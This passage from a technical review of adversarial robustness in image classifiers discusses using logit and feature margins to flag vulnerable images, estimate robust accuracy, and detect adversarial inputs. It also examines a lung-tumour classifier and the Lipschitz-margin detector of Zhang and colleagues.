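| Preset class centres | 69.3 | 87.2 |
| Adversarial, usual loss (two versions) | 78.9 and 82.2 | 73.7 and 76.0 |

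Gradients play no part here, so gradient masking can't have inflated the results. Samanta and colleagues' method also improved accuracy under noise. These experiments make it more plausible that good separation is one cause of the resistance to corruption that Ho and colleagues measured, and not just a by-product of better networks.

Random noise moves an image much less than an attack does along the directions that matter most, so some extra room in feature space may be enough to protect against it. Adversarial training made the networks worse at handling rotation, while preset centres made them better. Which network is most robust therefore depends on the changes it will face.

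## Diagnosing vulnerability from features

Measures of how the classes cluster are unreliable for choosing between networks, but features may still help to compare images within one network. Someone who runs a classifier could use features to find vulnerable images before anyone attacks them, or to recognise adversarial images that an attacker has already made.

### A procedure for finding vulnerable images

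The experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a procedure for networks with robust training. The user first chooses a norm and a perturbation budget, and then follows these steps:

1. Take a random sample of a few hundred images from the source that the network will face in use.
2. Run a minimum-distance attack such as FAB on each image, with no limit on the size of the change, to estimate its input margin.
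3. Calculate Kendall's τ between the input margins and the logit margins. If it is low, the network is not margin consistent enough for the remaining steps.
4. Find the logit margin that 95% of the sample's vulnerable images do not exceed, and use it as the threshold.
5. Flag every new image whose logit margin is at or below the threshold. This needs only the ordinary pass through the network.
6. Send the flagged images to a stronger attack or a formal verifier.

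Suppose half of 10,000 new images are vulnerable and the threshold catches 95% of those. It then catches 4,750 and misses 250. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, the share of safe images that fall below the threshold. The table compares AD10 and DI0, the most and least margin-consistent of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study.

| | AD10 | DI0 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 13.26% | 82.56% |
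| False alarms among 5,000 safe images | 663 | 4,128 |
| Images flagged | 5,413 | 8,878 |
| Vulnerable share of flagged images | 88% | 54% |
| Vulnerable share of unflagged images | 5% | 22% |

For AD10, the flag is informative and saves a lot of verification time. At 100 seconds per image, the limit in one verification benchmark, checking all 10,000 images could take 11.6 days, while checking only the flagged ones would take at most 6.3 days. For DI0, the flag is almost useless. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images would require flagging 9,500 images at random, and using the logit margin reduces this by only 622.

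The share of flagged images that are false alarms also depends on how common vulnerable images are. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 images were vulnerable and AD10's rates stayed the same, the threshold would flag 950 vulnerable images and 1,193 safe ones, so most flagged images would be safe.

In the 30 networks other than DI0 and XU80, the false-positive rate was between 12.36% and 32.76%. This rate is worth checking as well as the AUROC. XU80's AUROC is much better than DI0's, but its false-positive rate is slightly worse, at 83.42%. A small group of vulnerable images with large logit margins can raise the threshold so far that it also covers most of the safe images.

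Two changes to the score can reduce false positives. The pseudo-margin, which a small extra network learns from the features, lowered the false-positive rate to 51.13% for DI0 and 33.00% for XU80. The exact feature margin lowered AD10's rate from 13.26% to 11.50% (from 663 false positives to 575). Ngnawé and colleagues prefer the logit margin because it is faster when there are many classes, but with ten classes the exact margin needs only nine divisions per image once the distances between the weight vectors are stored.

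A flagged image may still be labelled correctly. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a vulnerable image can be on either side of the correct boundary, and the network may be wrong about an image that is far from any boundary. The input margin also does not measure how many directions are dangerous. Two images can be equally far from the boundary while a much larger part of one image's surroundings belongs to another class.

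### Estimating robust accuracy from a few hundred attacks

The same threshold can help estimate a network's robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random 500 of the 10,000 test images and tried thresholds that caught at least 80% of the vulnerable images among them. For each threshold, they calculated the share of the 500 that were correctly classified with a logit margin above it. They kept the threshold whose share best matched the robust accuracy of the 500, then applied it to the full test set.

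The usual 95% threshold could be a poor choice for estimating how many images are vulnerable. In the AD10 example, it flags 5,413 images when only 5,000 are vulnerable, which would make the network look less robust than it is. The number of flagged images is a good estimate only if the misses and false alarms cancel out.

The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly margin-consistent networks, but not for DI0 and XU80. For most networks, attacking 300 images was enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points.

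Logit margins may add little to an ordinary random sample when estimating robust accuracy. If the true robust accuracy is 50%, someone who attacks 300 random images and reports the share that withstand the attack will be wrong by about 2.3 percentage points on average. The margins are more useful when the images are unlabelled, because the share of images with margins above the threshold still estimates how many are safe. In a strongly margin-consistent network, the margins also showed which classes were less robust than others.

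### An application to lung cancer

Sabouri Rad and colleagues used logit margins in their lung-tumour classifier mainly to guide training. The network divides each microscope slide into patches, averages the patches' features with more weight on the informative ones, and computes one logit margin for the slide. Slides with small margins count up to 2.5 times as much in the training loss.

The full method raised the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet from 91.73% to 95.89%, or about six more correct slides out of 143. A 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer improved by 4.17 and 3.20 points. The three networks were only 73.1% to 80.1% accurate on slides from an outside dataset with different scanning methods. The diagnostic procedure may have the same problem, since a threshold set on one hospital's slides may not suit another's.

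These results don't show that small logit margins identify vulnerable slides. Sabouri Rad and colleagues report no attacks on the slides, so the logit margins can't be compared with input margins. Their main comparison adds two new loss terms one after the other, and doesn't isolate the effect of giving more weight to slides with small margins.

The statistical evidence for the improvement is also doubtful. The reported value from McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same cases, is 16.42 for the 101-layer ResNet. Unless the test pooled several training runs, this value can't be larger than the net gain in correctly classified cases, which is about six.

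### Are images near the boundary adversarial?

Yousefzadeh proposes, as a rule of thumb, that any image very close to a boundary in feature space is probably adversarial. The rule worked for every adversarial image Yousefzadeh tested, but it seems to conflict with Su and colleagues' finding that attacks move an image's features close to the centre of another class.

The two studies used attacks with different goals. Yousefzadeh names DeepFool, which stops once it has crossed the boundary, and PGD, but gives no settings for PGD. The PGD attack in the other study takes all ten steps, even if the label has already changed. An attack that stops when the label first changes would explain why all of Yousefzadeh's adversarial images were so close to the boundary.

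The point at which an attack stops matters, as image A from the invented example of two images in the wrong order shows. Its class leads by 4, and the lead falls by 40 per unit of distance in the most damaging direction, so the label changes at a distance of 0.1. A minimal attack stops there, with the two classes almost tied. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can continue for another 0.1. If the rate stays the same and no third class interferes, the wrong class then leads by 4. The altered image is then as far from the boundary in feature space as the original was, so no threshold on the feature margin can separate them.

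Ngnawé and colleagues also made adversarial images with FAB, another minimal attack, and these mostly fit the rule. For AD10, 99% of them had logit margins of 0.01 or less, while the threshold for flagging vulnerable images was 1.20. The gap was smaller for CU80, where 99% had margins of 1.32 or less and the threshold was 2.02.

The rule can therefore catch attacks that stop early, but an attacker can avoid it by using more of the budget. Feature-based detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

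A test based on the input margin is harder for an attacker to evade. Undoing an adversarial change restores the original label, so an adversarial image made within the budget has an input margin no larger than the budget, even if its features are deep inside the wrong class. A perfect test for small input margins would therefore catch every such image, but it would also flag every unaltered image that is vulnerable.

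### The Lipschitz-margin detector

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a detector based on a similar argument. They assume the attacker knows the network and the detector but can change an image by at most ε in the l2 norm. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious images, which might then go to a human reviewer.

Let q be the logit margin, x the original image and x̂ the adversarial one. Between x and x̂, the lead of the original class over the new one falls from at least q(x) to at most −q(x̂), a change of at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the whole network has Lipschitz constant L, the lead can change by at most √2 · L · ε, so

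q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The defender doesn't know q(x) but knows it can't be negative, so refusing every image with a logit margin of √2 · L · ε or less catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used. This guarantee requires a valid L. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

They report that this test refused 31.5% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.3, compared with 59.0% for a rule that refuses images with a certified radius below the budget. But the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2 · L, so the two rules are identical when they use the same constants. The difference probably comes from how they calculated the radii, not from the new argument.

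For ordinary networks, where no useful L is available, they use a local estimate. The defender runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image z, staying within the budget and stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q(z′) be the lead that z's label still has there, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The simpler of their two detectors estimates

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

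and refuses the image if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε

Substituting the estimate into the test turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′). The condition then holds exactly when q(z′) is zero or negative, so the detector rejects an image exactly when the defender's own attack can change its label. The detector therefore tests for a small input margin, and it requires running the attack on every incoming image.

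Their other detector also searches for a nearby point with a larger logit margin. It rejects every image on which the same attack succeeds, and some on which the attack fails. The table gives this detector's results, except for SortNet, where the figures are for the guaranteed test.

| Network | Dataset | Budget (l2) | Adversarial images refused (%) | Unaltered images refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
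| VGG-16, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100 | 29.9 |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100 | 93.6 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet | 0.5 | 99.3 | 32.8 |
| SortNet, guaranteed test | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10.5 |
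| SortNet, guaranteed test | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100 | 58.5 |

Most of the unaltered images that the detector refuses are in fact vulnerable. At a budget of 0.5, the defender's attack can change an ordinary network's label for nearly any CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training leaves fewer images vulnerable, so the detector refuses fewer of them. For l-infinity changes, the detector refused 90.5% of unaltered images on the ordinary VGG-16 at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

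The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as certified if L′ is large enough for the argument to hold for that adversarial image and its original. On the ordinary VGG-16, this condition held for 75.0% of successful attacks at a budget of 0.1. On the ImageNet ResNet, it held for 64% to 80%, depending on the budget. But checking the condition requires the original image, which a defender doesn't have, so a defender can't certify the refusal of a new image.

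They also tested an attack designed to account for the detector, which tries to maximize a wrong class's lead. None of these attacks got past either detector on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts changed the label and got past the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% did so with the other. The certified share on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1 fell from 75.0% to 8.5%, though using the largest of several estimates of L raised it to 77.5%.

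To escape the simpler detector, however, an adversarial image has to resist the defender's ten-step attack, which is not quite the same as having a large lead. An attack designed to make those ten steps fail would be a harder test.

### What low and high feature margins justify saying

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, in any classifier, a change to an image can alter the label only if it moves the logit vector by at least the logit margin divided by √2. If the margin is 10, for example, a change that moves the logits by less than about 7.1 cannot alter the label. How large a pixel change is needed to move them that far depends on how sensitive the network is near the image.

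In a network with ordinary training, a low feature margin suggests that the image is ambiguous to the network, like the bird on wires, or that a minimal attack has altered it. A high margin means that the network separates the image clearly from the other classes. The image may still not be robust, because a tiny change to the pixels may erase the margin. It may also have been altered already, since an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget can produce a high margin too.

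The Lipschitz constant of the network's linear head is easy to find, but it doesn't help diagnose vulnerability. Yousefzadeh calculated a constant of 6.122 for the head of the 20-layer ResNet, which limits how much the scores can change when the features move. There is no similarly useful limit on how far a change in the pixels can move the features.

In an adversarially trained network, a margin is little evidence of whether an image is vulnerable until attacks on a sample of images have shown a high τ. After that, it is reasonable to conclude that an unaltered image is probably vulnerable if its margin is low and probably safe if its margin is high. These conclusions apply only to the norm and budget used to set the threshold, and to images from the same source as the sample. They don't cover images that an attacker has designed to have a high margin.

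If a network has a small, known Lipschitz constant, a high feature margin certifies a radius around the image within which no change can alter the predicted label. If this radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the image also can't be an adversarial image made within that budget, because every image close enough to be the original has the same predicted label. A low margin is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. A successful attack is the quickest way to show that the image is vulnerable.
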